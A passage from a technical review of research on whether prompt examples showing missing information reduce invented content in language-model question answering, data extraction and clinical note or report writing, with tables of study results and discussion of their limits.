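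The instruction worked better than the absence example in all nine cases. The difference was small for the Flan models on SQuAD and NQ, but reached 23 points for Flan-T5 on MuSiQue. Adding the absence example to a prompt that already had the instruction gained at most 1.4 points for the Flan models and 3 to 13 points for OPT-IML.

Even OPT-IML scored best on all three datasets with the instruction and no examples. Complete examples lowered its scores, and the absence example recovered only part of the loss. A user who needs examples for another reason, such as to show a layout, has good reason to make one of them an absence example. Someone who only wants these models to abstain would do about as well with the instruction alone, and better with OPT-IML.

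### The cost on questions that have answers

A model that abstains more may also decline questions it could have answered. Slobodkin and colleagues checked for this with a different score, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The table gives this score for answerable questions only, first with two complete examples and then with the full hint prompt.

| Model | SQuAD | NQ | MuSiQue |
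|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 94.2 → 91.1 | 80.3 → 67.3 | 76.9 → 69.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 94.6 → 92.7 | 74.7 → 72.4 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| OPT-IML | 89.6 → 73.8 | 77.8 → 56.3 | 63.9 → 63.0 |

Every score fell. Wrong answers and abstentions both lower this measure, so it is only a rough guide to over-omission. The loss for the absence example alone was not reported. The average loss was 8.3% with the instruction and no examples.

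Whether the hint prompt helps overall depends on how many questions lack an answer. On NQ, it lowered OPT-IML's score on answerable questions by 21.5 points. The model's overall scores imply that it gained about 79 points on unanswerable ones. These changes would cancel out if about 21% of questions were unanswerable. For Flan-UL2, the break-even share is only about 3%. In the test, 69% of questions were unanswerable, so the hint greatly improved OPT-IML's overall score. For a user whose documents nearly always contain the answer, the same hint would have made OPT-IML worse overall.

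This loss is also relevant to the two accounts of in-context learning. If examples and instructions only made models answer "unanswerable" more often, regardless of the passage, performance on answerable questions should have fallen about as much as performance on unanswerable ones rose. It fell much less, so the models must have taken the passage into account. Some of the loss may still come from a general increase in abstaining.

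### Answerability inside the model

The previous section left open whether a model can notice that something is missing. Slobodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this inside their models. They recorded the long list of numbers in a model's last layer as it produced the first token of its answer, for 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset. They then trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict whether the question was answerable.

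The classifiers did far better than the models' own replies. Flan-T5 without a hint scored 37.3 on SQuAD, but a classifier using its last layer scored 89.9. On MuSiQue, the figures were 8.2 and 77.5. Across all models and datasets, the classifiers scored at least 75 with the regular prompt. Classifiers that used the first layer, before the model has combined the question with the passage, scored below 50. The NQ results are weaker evidence, since classifier scores of 86 or 87 are again not far above the 82 that comes from always predicting "unanswerable".

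A classifier might find information that the model itself never uses. To test for this, the researchers took the pattern that the classifier relied on and removed it from Flan-UL2's last layer during the first step of the model's answer. On SQuAD, the model's score for spotting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its score on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. Whether the model abstained therefore depended on at least some of this information.

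Even when the model's top-ranked answer was invented, its other candidates also often included an abstention. The researchers found this using beam search, a method that keeps several candidate answers as the model writes. The more candidates they kept, the more often they found an abstention among them.

In most cases, adding the hint hardly changed how well the classifiers did. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD, the score went from 89.9 to 89.4. The hint seems mainly to have changed how the models responded to missing information that they already detected. This resembles the commenter's point about GPT-3, that a prompt can make abstaining more likely without improving detection. That effect is useful here because the models were already fairly good at detection but answered anyway.

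The same may not hold for summaries and reports, because no question directs the model to a particular item.

### Absurd questions about images

Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Task Performance*, studied ten models that take both images and text, with 3 billion to 80 billion parameters. In one test, the models answered questions about photographs. About 22% of the questions were absurd, meaning they had nothing to do with the picture, and the correct reply to those was "doesnotapply". The researchers drew the examples at random from the same dataset and gave no instruction to abstain, so the models had to learn the reply from the examples.

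Abstention improved as the number of examples increased. The table gives the abstention F1 for two of the models. It also gives the average number of absurd examples in a prompt, and the chance of having none, if 22% of the examples were absurd.

| Examples in the prompt | Absurd examples, on average | Chance of no absurd example | OpenFlamingo v2 (9B) | IDEFICS (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 37% | 28.3 | 32.0 |
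| 8 | 1.8 | 14% | 42.0 | 47.5 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 2% | 51.8 | 60.2 |
| 32 | 7.0 | under 0.1% | 56.4 | 67.5 |

With four examples, more than a third of prompts would have contained no example of abstention, and OpenFlamingo did no better than the 29.0 it scored with no image examples. This fits the idea that the absurd examples were what helped, but doesn't prove it, because the total number of examples rose along with the number of absurd ones. A cleaner test would have kept the total fixed and varied only the share of absurd examples.

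This didn't lower the models' accuracy across all questions, which rose from 45.4% to 61.9% for IDEFICS and from 40.9% to 46.6% for OpenFlamingo as the number of examples increased from 4 to 32.

An instruction to reply "doesnotapply" helped when there were few examples. For an older OpenFlamingo model, it raised the abstention score from 31.0 to 38.3 with four examples but made no difference with 16, presumably because the examples had already made the rule clear.

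Shukor and colleagues also asked the model, in a second step, whether the question could be answered from the image. When its answer was no, they replaced its first answer with "doesnotapply". With four examples in each step, this raised OpenFlamingo v2's abstention score from 28.3 to 42.5. Fox and colleagues saw a similar benefit from closed questions when models checked clinical notes for omissions.

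The results for captioning were different. Shukor and colleagues gave the models photographs with human-written captions as examples, then measured the percentage of new captions that mentioned an object not in the picture. They concluded that using more than four examples increases hallucination, but their detailed results for four models show a clear rise in only one.

| Model | 4 examples | 8 | 16 | 32 |
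|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v1 (9B) | 13.5% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 (9B) | 5.0% | 6.9% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| IDEFICS (9B) | 9.4% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| IDEFICS (9B), instruction-tuned | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Extra captioning examples didn't make any of these four models invent less, and they clearly made one invent more. The captioning examples were all complete, while many examples in the question test showed the model how to abstain. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause, but both results are what we would expect if a model must see examples of abstention to learn to abstain.

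The captioning result is more relevant to long documents because a caption, like a report, is free text in which the model chooses what to mention. It suggests that many good, complete examples won't reliably stop a model from inventing details.

### Questions without a source

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), Yin, Sun and colleagues tested abstention using questions without a passage or image. Their dataset, SelfAware, has 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 with no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Because the models had no source, their wrong answers aren't unsupported content in the sense used so far, and the results are only indirect evidence.

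They compared a bare question, a question with an instruction, and a question preceded by six examples. Three of the examples were answerable, and the other three ended "Thus, the answer is unknown." In one of those three, which comes close to an absence example, the question is how many buses a class of 39 students and "several teachers" will need, and the answer explains that this depends on the number of teachers.

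The examples helped most with davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, whose F1 for spotting unanswerable questions improved by 27.96% over a prompt with only the question. The prompt with examples had no instruction to abstain, so an instruction can't explain the gain. But the researchers didn't test a prompt with six answerable examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the three examples that ended in "unknown".

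The scoring may also have favoured the examples. A program counted a reply as uncertain if part of it closely resembled one of 16 reference sentences. The first was "The answer is unknown.", which a model would match exactly if it copied the ending of the examples. The program might not recognise doubt expressed in other words, and in a check on 100 replies to bare questions, it missed 15% of the uncertain ones. Some of the improvement could therefore be a change of phrasing.

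### Somewhat newer models

A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that ChatGPT handled nonsense questions without a special prompt, which made the early nonsense prompts look less necessary. Otherwise reasonable questions with missing information remained harder. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, tested Llama 3 (8B), Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on questions paired with either a relevant or an irrelevant passage. They first asked each model every question several times without a passage, to estimate which answers it already knew. They counted a question as unanswerable if the model didn't know the answer and the passage didn't supply it, which was true of a quarter of the inputs.

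Each prompt had two examples. Without an instruction to abstain, the models almost never abstained, and their abstention F1 ranged from 0 to 2.2 across three datasets. Adding the instruction raised it to between 45 and 57, compared with 40 for a system that always abstains. The instruction also reduced the share of all inputs that the models answered correctly from about 50% to between 21% and 45%, depending on the model and dataset.

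This comparison tests the instruction and doesn't isolate the effect of an example with no answer. It does show that two examples in a prompt and more recent training than the Flan models had were not enough to make these models abstain, and that the loss on answerable questions can be much larger than the one Slobodkin and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this loss to irrelevant passages. When the passage didn't help but the model could answer without it, the instruction often led the model to abstain. A user who wants only what the source supports would count many of those abstentions as correct.

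## Does the effect carry over to reports, summaries and data extraction?

The effect may carry over in part, but the evidence is much thinner than for question answering. The only direct test found is from 2022 and used GPT-3 for data extraction. An additional example with missing information made GPT-3 far more likely to return an empty answer, but the increase was almost as large for sentences that contained something to extract as for sentences that didn't. No experiments were found that add or remove such an example for clinical notes, summaries or text written from tables. Recent clinical studies count invented details carefully, but they vary the instructions, the template or the model while keeping any examples the same.

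### Why a report is harder than a question

A model answering a question decides once whether to answer or abstain, but a model writing a report has to make that decision many times. For the woman with the cough, it has to state her medication, mark her allergy status as missing, and then go back to stating the plan. A model that wrongly answered only 5% of unanswerable questions would do very well on a question-answering test. But if a model had a 5% chance of inventing a value for each gap in a record, independently of the others, a report on a record with ten gaps would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of containing at least one invention.

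A template can also encourage a model to fill in every field, because most completed forms have some value after "Allergies:", and so do the complete examples in a prompt. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found errors that fit this pattern in summaries of thrombectomy reports, which describe the removal of a clot from a brain artery. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. About three-quarters of the hallucinations concerned either the side of the vessel or which vessel the doctors had reopened, details that such reports emphasise and repeat. Some of these errors may be misreadings of details that were in the report, so this is only weak evidence about how models handle missing information. But in at least one case, a model named arteries that were not in the findings.

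In a report, the right way to handle a missing item may also be to leave it out. In question answering, a model can copy "unanswerable" from an example. But an example report that omits the allergy line gives the model no phrase to copy and shows only that "Plan:" comes straight after "Medication:". If the output-frequency account is right, an example that marks the gap should therefore work better than one that omits the line.

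Omissions are more ambiguous in free prose. Every report leaves out many things, mostly because they don't matter. When an example summary doesn't mention allergies, it gives the model little evidence of whether the writer lacked the information or thought it unimportant. A fixed list of headings removes some of this ambiguity.

### Adding an example with nothing to extract

In information extraction, a model reads a text and lists the items of a given kind, such as diseases. Often there are none. Up to half the sentences in BC5CDR-disease, a dataset of medical abstracts, name no disease. Zhao and colleagues left such cases out of one of their extraction tests with GPT-3. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022) included them and tested this report's question directly.

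The researchers gave GPT-3 two example sentences, one that named a disease and one that didn't. They then added a third example, also with no disease, and measured the change in the probability of an empty answer, averaged over three randomly chosen prompts. The last column below gives the change in the odds of an empty answer (its probability divided by the probability of any other answer), calculated from those averages.

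| Sentence to process | One absence example of two | Two absence examples of three | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no disease (an empty answer is right) | 19.4% | 49.1% | × 4.0 |
| Names a disease (an empty answer is wrong) | 15.8% | 40.9% | × 3.7 |

The odds of an empty answer rose by nearly the same factor in both rows, as the output-frequency account predicts. If GPT-3 had learned to return an empty answer only when there was nothing to list, the odds in the second row should have stayed low. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 struggled to infer this rule and became more likely to give an empty answer whatever the sentence contained.

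If we treat the probabilities as rates, then in a set of 100 sentences where half name a disease, the extra example would add about 15 correct empty answers. It would also make the model miss every disease in about 13 more sentences.

This differs from what Slobodkin and colleagues found, possibly because their models already detected missing information fairly well. GPT-3's answers differed little between the two kinds of sentence even before the change (19.4% against 15.8%). An absence example may therefore help a model that already detects missing information, but mostly cause omissions in one that doesn't.

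The test added a second absence example to a prompt that already had one, so it can't show the effect of the first. It also raised both the number of examples and the share of them that were empty, and either change could have affected the results. The model was the original GPT-3, which had no special training in following instructions, so the figures can't be used to predict how current models behave.

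The same study has a second result on over-omission. In its main test, the researchers gave GPT-3 up to ten examples per prompt, chosen from 100 annotated sentences for their similarity to the sentence being tested. GPT-3 found 35.0% of the diseases. When the researchers removed every sentence without a disease from the data, it found 59.3%. These figures measure recall, which counts only diseases that are present, so removing empty sentences from the test set can't raise them directly. The researchers attribute the gain to removing empty examples from the prompts. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on the same sentences, gained only about 4 points.

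GPT-3 made the opposite error when asked how two drugs interact. Most pairs in the dataset don't interact, but GPT-3 rarely answered "none", and only 9.6% of the interactions it reported were correct. The researchers blame misleading surface cues, such as the phrase "expected to behave similarly". The mix of examples may also have contributed, because the researchers balanced the 100 annotated cases across five labels and so only a fifth were labelled "none". They didn't vary that share, so its effect is unknown.

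### False positives when there is nothing to find

In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested the models of that time on nine datasets covering names, relations and events. The models had a strong tendency towards false positives, often reporting something when the input contained nothing to extract. The researchers attribute this partly to hallucination and partly to marking the wrong stretch of text.

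Even a modest false-positive rate can make most of a model's output wrong when most candidates are empty. ACE05, a dataset of news events, has about 38 empty candidates for every real event. A model that labelled 10% of the empty ones as events would report about 3.8 false events for each real one. Even if it found every real event, only about 21% of its output would be right.

In one of Ma and colleagues' systems, small trained models handled the easy cases, most of which contained nothing to extract, and GPT-4 judged only the hard ones. Scores fell sharply when GPT-4 judged every case.

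| Dataset | GPT-4 judges hard cases only (F1) | GPT-4 judges every case (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| FewNERD (names) | 62.4 | 12.5 |
| TACREV (relations) | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| ACE05 (events) | 66.5 | 5.4 |

The comparison shows how much a system can gain by not sending empty inputs to a model that tends to invent content for them. It can't show whether examples with missing information would have prevented the drop, because GPT-4 had no worked examples in either column.

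Newer studies include examples with negative answers but don't isolate their effect. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), models had to recognise light verb constructions, phrases such as "take a walk" in which the noun carries most of the meaning. The prompt gave a positive and a negative example for each of several verbs. Llama 3.1 8B still labelled many ordinary phrases as light verb constructions, while Qwen 2.5 rejected nearly all the ordinary phrases but missed more real constructions. This suggests that models can still favour one answer when the prompt balances positive and negative examples, though the task is classification and only loosely related to empty outputs in extraction.

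Examples also affect extraction in ways unrelated to missing information. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), a single example raised the score of SmolLM2, a small model, from 3.72% to 30.75%, perhaps by showing the categories and level of detail required. In *Problem Solved?* (2025), a study of documents with complex layouts, one example lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.670 to 0.608. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) found that scores on noisy forms depended on which three examples the prompt contained. A fair test of an example with missing information therefore has to compare it with a complete example that is otherwise as similar as possible, because a comparison with a prompt that has no examples would also include these other effects.

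People who design extraction prompts often rely on an instruction. The protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a prostate-cancer study, includes a prompt that has no examples and requires a null for every variable the source doesn't mention. The researchers also plan to discard any value whose supporting quotation they can't find in the document, which would catch many invented values whatever the prompt.

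*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses a prompt that asks whether hospital discharge summaries report items such as kidney injury or alcohol use, with the possible values "yes", "no" and "not_documented". The prompt has a sample phrase for "yes" ("patient developed AKI during admission") and for "no" ("patient denies alcohol use"), but for "not_documented" it has only an explanation that silence is not evidence of absence. The natural example of "not_documented" would be a whole note that never mentions alcohol, whereas "yes" and "no" need only a phrase. This may be one reason why examples of missing information are uncommon.

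### Clinical notes written from a conversation

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. With a range that wide, comparing a study that used examples with one that didn't would reveal little about the examples' effect, so only comparisons within a study are useful.

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, most of which tested a way of getting GPT-4 to write notes on primary-care consultations. Each experiment used the same number of consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The table shows three of the methods, with counts for 25 notes each.

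| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (Experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template and style rules (Experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts extracted first (Experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The researchers varied the instructions, the template, the output format and the number of steps. None of the changes the article describes involved worked examples, so the study didn't test absence examples, though its results show how much other changes can matter.

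The drop from four major hallucinations to one is weak evidence. If both prompts were equally likely to produce each of the five errors, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. The fall in omissions rests on larger numbers, and the rise to 25 major hallucinations is also too large to dismiss as chance. That rise contrasts with Fox and colleagues' result, in which models checked notes better when they first listed the facts in the transcript. In Asgari and colleagues' version, GPT-4 wrote the note from the extracted facts, so any mistake in the list could carry over into the note.

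All six prompts printed in the article tell GPT-4 to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" for missing information, so that instruction can't explain any of the differences between their results. Four of the six also gave GPT-4 a fixed set of fields to fill in. Between the first and last of these four versions, major omissions fell from 61 to none, while hallucinations, already rare, fell from four to three. These results fit the idea that a fixed set of fields with a marker for gaps limits hallucination, but that is only a guess without a version that lacked the marker for comparison.

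An absence example might also resolve conflicts between instructions, such as those in the Experiment 8 prompt. That prompt has three rules for missing information: write "[NOT MENTIONED]", leave out any section that has no information, and give a problem's status as "unknown". A separate rule requires the note to document whether drug allergies "are present or not". If nobody mentioned allergies in the consultation, these rules conflict, and the last one could lead the model to write "no known allergies". An example whose note had "Allergies: [NOT MENTIONED]" would show the model what to write. Nobody has tested whether adding one would work better than rewriting the rules.

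### Marking gaps without an example

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared clinical notes that two models wrote from the same 250 synthetic consultations. GPT-4.1, which was no longer among the strongest models by late 2026, wrote an average of 3.44 placeholders such as "Not documented" per note. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 9,250 pairs of transcripts and notes, wrote none.

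For a patient with a benign tumour in the spine, GPT-4.1 wrote "Not documented" for past medical history, allergies, social and family history, and vital signs. Gemma's note left these lines out. Both notes got full marks for factual accuracy. Both are acceptable ways to deal with a gap, in the terms used for the cough patient.

Both models received the same prompt, which had no worked examples. It specified "Not documented" only for a missing main complaint, and "any mentioned" for allergies. The rules for the section that contains vital signs included an instruction to omit absent data. GPT-4.1 still marked missing items throughout the note. A model that already does this has less to learn from an example with missing information, though the example could still teach it how the user wants missing items handled.

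Gemma's notes may show the effect of examples given through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it isn't in-context learning, but the training pairs still demonstrate the task. Gemma used the headings "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:" from those pairs in all 250 notes, although the prompt asked for full words. Fatehi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had a stronger effect on surface form than the instruction did. Fine-tuning could also explain why Gemma left out empty lines, if the training notes left them out too. But the models also differed in size and developer, and the study was not designed to find the cause.

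The study also cannot show that marking gaps prevents invention. After up to three rounds of writing and correction, the verifier found 1 critical hallucination in GPT-4.1's notes and 13 in Gemma's, but the models' general ability could account for that difference. The verifier also skipped generic lines in the plan, such as "monitor symptoms" or "educate the patient". A model might add such lines to fill a thin section, so the counts could miss unsupported content in either model's notes.

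Fatehi and colleagues think the placeholders account for part of GPT-4.1's lead in completeness (98.5% against Gemma's 95.2%). It's hard to see how, because the scoring instructions limit completeness to facts that are in the conversation. Anyone comparing prompts should check whether placeholders affect the score by themselves.

### One-sentence summaries in the emergency department

Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, did test prompts both without and with examples. They used GPT-4o to write the opening sentence of an emergency doctor's note, which covers the patient's background and reason for coming. Without examples, the model often described events from an earlier hospital stay as if they belonged to the current visit. The researchers then added three examples to each prompt, using the past cases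 most similar to the new one, each with the sentence a doctor had written.

Missing information probably contributed to this error, though it may look like misreading. The model had notes from the patient's last admission, but almost nothing about the new visit beyond a short entry giving the reason for it, so it may have filled the gap with past events.

The researchers don't report how often the confusion occurred before or after the change, so we can't tell how much the examples helped. They chose the examples for similarity and didn't include one specifically to show missing information. Any benefit could come from seeing how doctors separate a patient's history from the present complaint.

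The final results don't settle this either, because all the model's sentences came from prompts with examples and were compared only with sentences written by doctors. In 99 cases, emergency doctors rated the model's sentences 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the doctors' sentences 3.40. The comparison may also favour the model, because the raters judged both sentences against the old notes and the stated complaint. The original doctor could also have used what the patient said that day, and a true detail from that conversation would have looked unsupported.

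For the same reason, the doctors' sentences are imperfect examples. If they contain details that the supplied notes lack, they show the model an output that goes beyond its source.

### Reports written from measurement tables

*Where to Decompose* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on turning tables into text. It covers electrodiagnostic reports, in which a doctor interprets electrical measurements of nerves and muscles. When the measurements are normal, the correct report gives no diagnosis. This resembles a sentence that mentions no disease, except that the model has to work out from the numbers that there is no diagnosis to report.

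Their prompt had two worked examples, both of carpal tunnel syndrome (a trapped nerve at the wrist), so neither showed a normal study. The researchers kept the examples the same and varied the input. Some prompts had only the measurements. Others had a list of diagnoses, either with the measurements or in place of them, taken from the doctor's report or from a separate diagnostic model. The table gives the number of diagnoses that each model invented across 103 normal studies.

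| Input | GPT-5.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 6 | 19 |
| Measurements and the doctor's list (empty) | 7 | 11 |
| Measurements and the predicted list | 13 | 19 |
| Predicted list only | 6 | 12 |

The second row is the most relevant because the doctor's list in these patients' prompts was empty. GPT-5.6 still invented seven diagnoses and Sonnet 4.6 eleven. The models may have inferred diagnoses from the measurements, or they may have failed to interpret an empty list as a normal study. Neither of the two examples showed that an empty list meant a normal study, because both patients had a diagnosis.

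In the third row, the problem is different because the unsupported content came from the input. GPT-5.6 gave about twice as many unsupported diagnoses when it had the predicted list, which sometimes contained false diagnoses. An absence example would be unlikely to fix this.

Across all 404 test studies, one of the automated judges counted 0.30 invented findings per report for GPT-5.6 and 0.59 for Sonnet 4.6 when the models had only the measurements. Adding the predicted list lowered these rates to 0.29 for GPT-5.6 and 0.31 for Sonnet 4.6. The examples stayed the same, so the added input nearly halved Sonnet 4.6's rate.

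The researchers could easily turn this set-up into a direct test by replacing one of the carpal tunnel cases with a normal study. The number of examples and the instruction would stay the same, as they did in Slobodkin and colleagues' work on questions. The researchers could then count invented diagnoses in the normal studies and missed diagnoses in the other 301, and record which diagnoses the models invented. If carpal tunnel syndrome became much rarer among the invented diagnoses after the swap, the models had probably been copying it from the examples.

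## What happens when the examples themselves contain unsupported content?

The model may add unsupported content too, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3 five examples with poor reference summaries, and the faithfulness of its summaries fell from 97% to 77%. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on hospital discharge instructions, and the difference between using faulty and cleaned examples was small enough to be chance. Neither group tested absence examples, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether those help.

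Both accounts of in-context learning predict harm. Suppose a user takes the earlier record of the woman with a sore throat, which has no allergy entry, and writes "Allergies: no known allergies" in the example summary. A writer who fills only supported fields would hardly ever do that, but a writer who fills every field might well. We can reuse the made-up numbers from the earlier calculation and swap the two likelihoods:

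0.3 × 0.02 ÷ (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.006 ÷ 0.671 ≈ 0.01

This one faulty example lowers the probability of "fill only supported fields" from 0.30 to about 0.01. If, as before, the model invents an allergy status 98% of the time under "fill every field" and 5% under the other rule, the chance of an invented status in the next summary rises from 70% to 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 97%. Adding a genuine absence example would only bring the chance back to 70%, because the two examples cancel out. On the output-frequency account, the faulty example makes "no known allergies" more likely simply because the phrase is in the prompt.

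Faulty example outputs seem to do more harm in text generation than in classification, where Min and colleagues found that random labels barely lowered accuracy. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) tested generation by giving a set share of the examples, such as 20% or 60%, wrong outputs. The generated text became significantly worse, and more so at higher shares. Using more examples didn't help and sometimes hurt. The researchers measured the general quality of the text, so these results don't show how much of the damage was unsupported content.

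### Why reference texts say more than their source

Faulty examples usually get into prompts by accident. Users take them from existing documents, whose writers often knew things that the model's source doesn't contain.

Maynez and colleagues checked BBC summaries and found that 73.1% added information that wasn't in the article, while only 7.4% misused material that was. The way the dataset was built explains much of this. Each "summary" is the journalist's opening sentence, and the "source" is the rest of the article, which needn't repeat what the opening told the reader.

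Systems trained on these pairs added details about as often, in 63% to 72% of their summaries. But the journalists knew the story and could add true facts, while most of what the systems added was false. Faulty examples can teach a model to add details without giving it the knowledge to get them right.

Radiology reports have a similar problem. A radiologist who has seen a patient's earlier scan may describe a collapsed lung as "new from prior exam". If a dataset pairs that report with the current scan alone, nothing in the source supports the comparison. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model. They trained one on single chest X-rays and their reports, and the other with the context that radiologists normally have, including earlier studies where these existed. They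 gave both versions X-rays without any context and counted the reports that contained words such as "new", "unchanged" or "worsened".

| Section of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (the radiologist's conclusions) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The word count is crude, because "increased" or "stable" can describe a single scan. The result also comes from fine-tuning, so it bears only indirectly on prompts. Still, it suggests a second way to repair a faulty example. Kang and colleagues left the comparisons in the reports and supplied the earlier scans that supported them. Because some patients had no earlier scans, the model could also learn when a comparison was appropriate. A user could do the same in a prompt by including one example with an earlier scan and one without.

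### Faulty examples in news summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested models with no examples and with five, using 100 articles from each of two news datasets. One was XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues used. The other was CNN/Daily Mail, whose reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that appeared with each article. The examples came from the same dataset as the test articles. Three annotators gave each summary a yes-or-no rating for whether it was faithful to its article, and the table shows the averages. The "Instruct" models had extra training in following instructions.

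| Model | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples | CNN/Daily Mail, no examples | CNN/Daily Mail, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 97% | 77% | 99% | 98% |
| Instruct Curie | 96% | 85% | 97% | 96% |
| Instruct Ada | 81% | 63% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 80% | 69% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-3 (6.7B) | 77% | 75% | 29% | 97% |

On XSum, all five models became less faithful when they were given examples. Zhang and colleagues blame the dataset's human-written reference summaries, which scored only 37% for faithfulness. The CNN/Daily Mail references scored 84%, and the Instruct models lost only 1 to 4 points on that dataset. We would expect this pattern if models learn from examples how closely to follow the source. It isn't proof, because the datasets differ in other ways, such as summary length: the researchers asked for one sentence on XSum and three on CNN/Daily Mail. They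 also didn't run the test with corrected XSum summaries as examples.

The models didn't sink to the level of their examples. Instruct Davinci still scored 77% after seeing references of a kind that scored 37%.

The two original GPT-3 models improved greatly on CNN/Daily Mail when given examples. Without them, even the larger model often failed to follow the instruction and wrote irrelevant text, so the benefit of being shown the task probably far outweighed the harm from a few faults in the reference summaries. These models are out of date, and current models rarely need an example just to produce a news summary.

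On XSum, the five examples made Instruct Davinci's summaries less faithful but raised their coherence rating from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5 and their relevance rating slightly. A user who compared the two sets of summaries without checking them against the articles would probably prefer the ones written with examples.

### Removing unsupported statements from discharge instructions

Hegselmann and colleagues corrected the examples and tested the model again, which the news study did not do. Their texts came from a Boston hospital. The source was the "brief hospital course", a section of the medical notes that describes the stay. The output was the discharge instructions, in which a doctor tells the patient in plain language what happened and what to do next.

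Two sixth-year medical students checked 100 of these doctor-written texts against their sources. For each error, they marked the shortest stretch of words that would have to change and gave it one of eleven labels. Nine labels covered types of unsupported content, such as a condition, a medication or a time. The other two covered contradictions of the source and incorrect medical facts. If the instructions told a patient to wear a sling for six weeks and the source gave no duration, the six weeks counted as an error. General advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, did not count as an error. The students worked separately and then agreed on a final set of labels.

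They found 286 errors in the 100 texts and labelled only 15 as contradictions. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that most of the 286 are not mistakes by the doctors. A doctor may have known something that was unrecorded or was in another part of the notes, or a plan may have changed just before the patient left. Like the BBC's opening sentences, the instructions can be correct even when the source in the dataset doesn't support them.

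The researchers then made a cleaned version of all 100 texts. They replaced unsupported statements with useful facts from the source where they could, and deleted the rest. GPT-4 received five random examples from the original set, five from the cleaned set, or none. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 70B twice, once on the 100 original texts and once on the 100 cleaned ones. All five set-ups produced instructions for the same 20 new patients, and the students checked the results without knowing which model had written each text. They also counted the important facts that each text left out.

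| Set-up | Errors per text (standard deviation) | Total errors in 20 texts | Missing key facts per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five original examples | 0.70 (0.86) | 14 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 0.40 (0.75) | 8 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 (0.60) | 9 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 100 original texts | 2.60 (2.39) | 52 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 100 cleaned texts | 1.55 (1.99) | 31 | 3.73 |

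All of GPT-4's errors were unsupported statements, while seven of Llama's were contradictions.

In their abstract, Hegselmann and colleagues describe the effect on GPT-4 as similar to the effect on Llama, but in their results they call the GPT-4 difference "only marginal". The standard deviations support the more cautious description. If we treat the two sets of 20 texts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 0.30 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so cleaning might have had no effect or even done slight harm. They call the effect on Llama strong, but the same rough method gives an interval of about −0.3 to 2.4 for its reduction of 1.05. Comparing the texts patient by patient might narrow both intervals.

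In one example, the researchers wrote an artificial record in which the hospital suggested a higher dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. The version of Llama trained on the original texts told the patient to take 1000 mg twice a day. The version trained on cleaned texts gave no dose and told the patient to see a doctor about the diabetes medication. Both versions wrongly told the patient to continue antibiotics at home.

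GPT-4 made eight errors with five cleaned examples and nine with no examples. A difference of one error across 20 texts is no evidence that the cleaned examples made GPT-4 invent less. If the original examples did increase GPT-4's errors, deleting them would have prevented nearly all of the increase. The texts written without examples also left out slightly fewer key facts.

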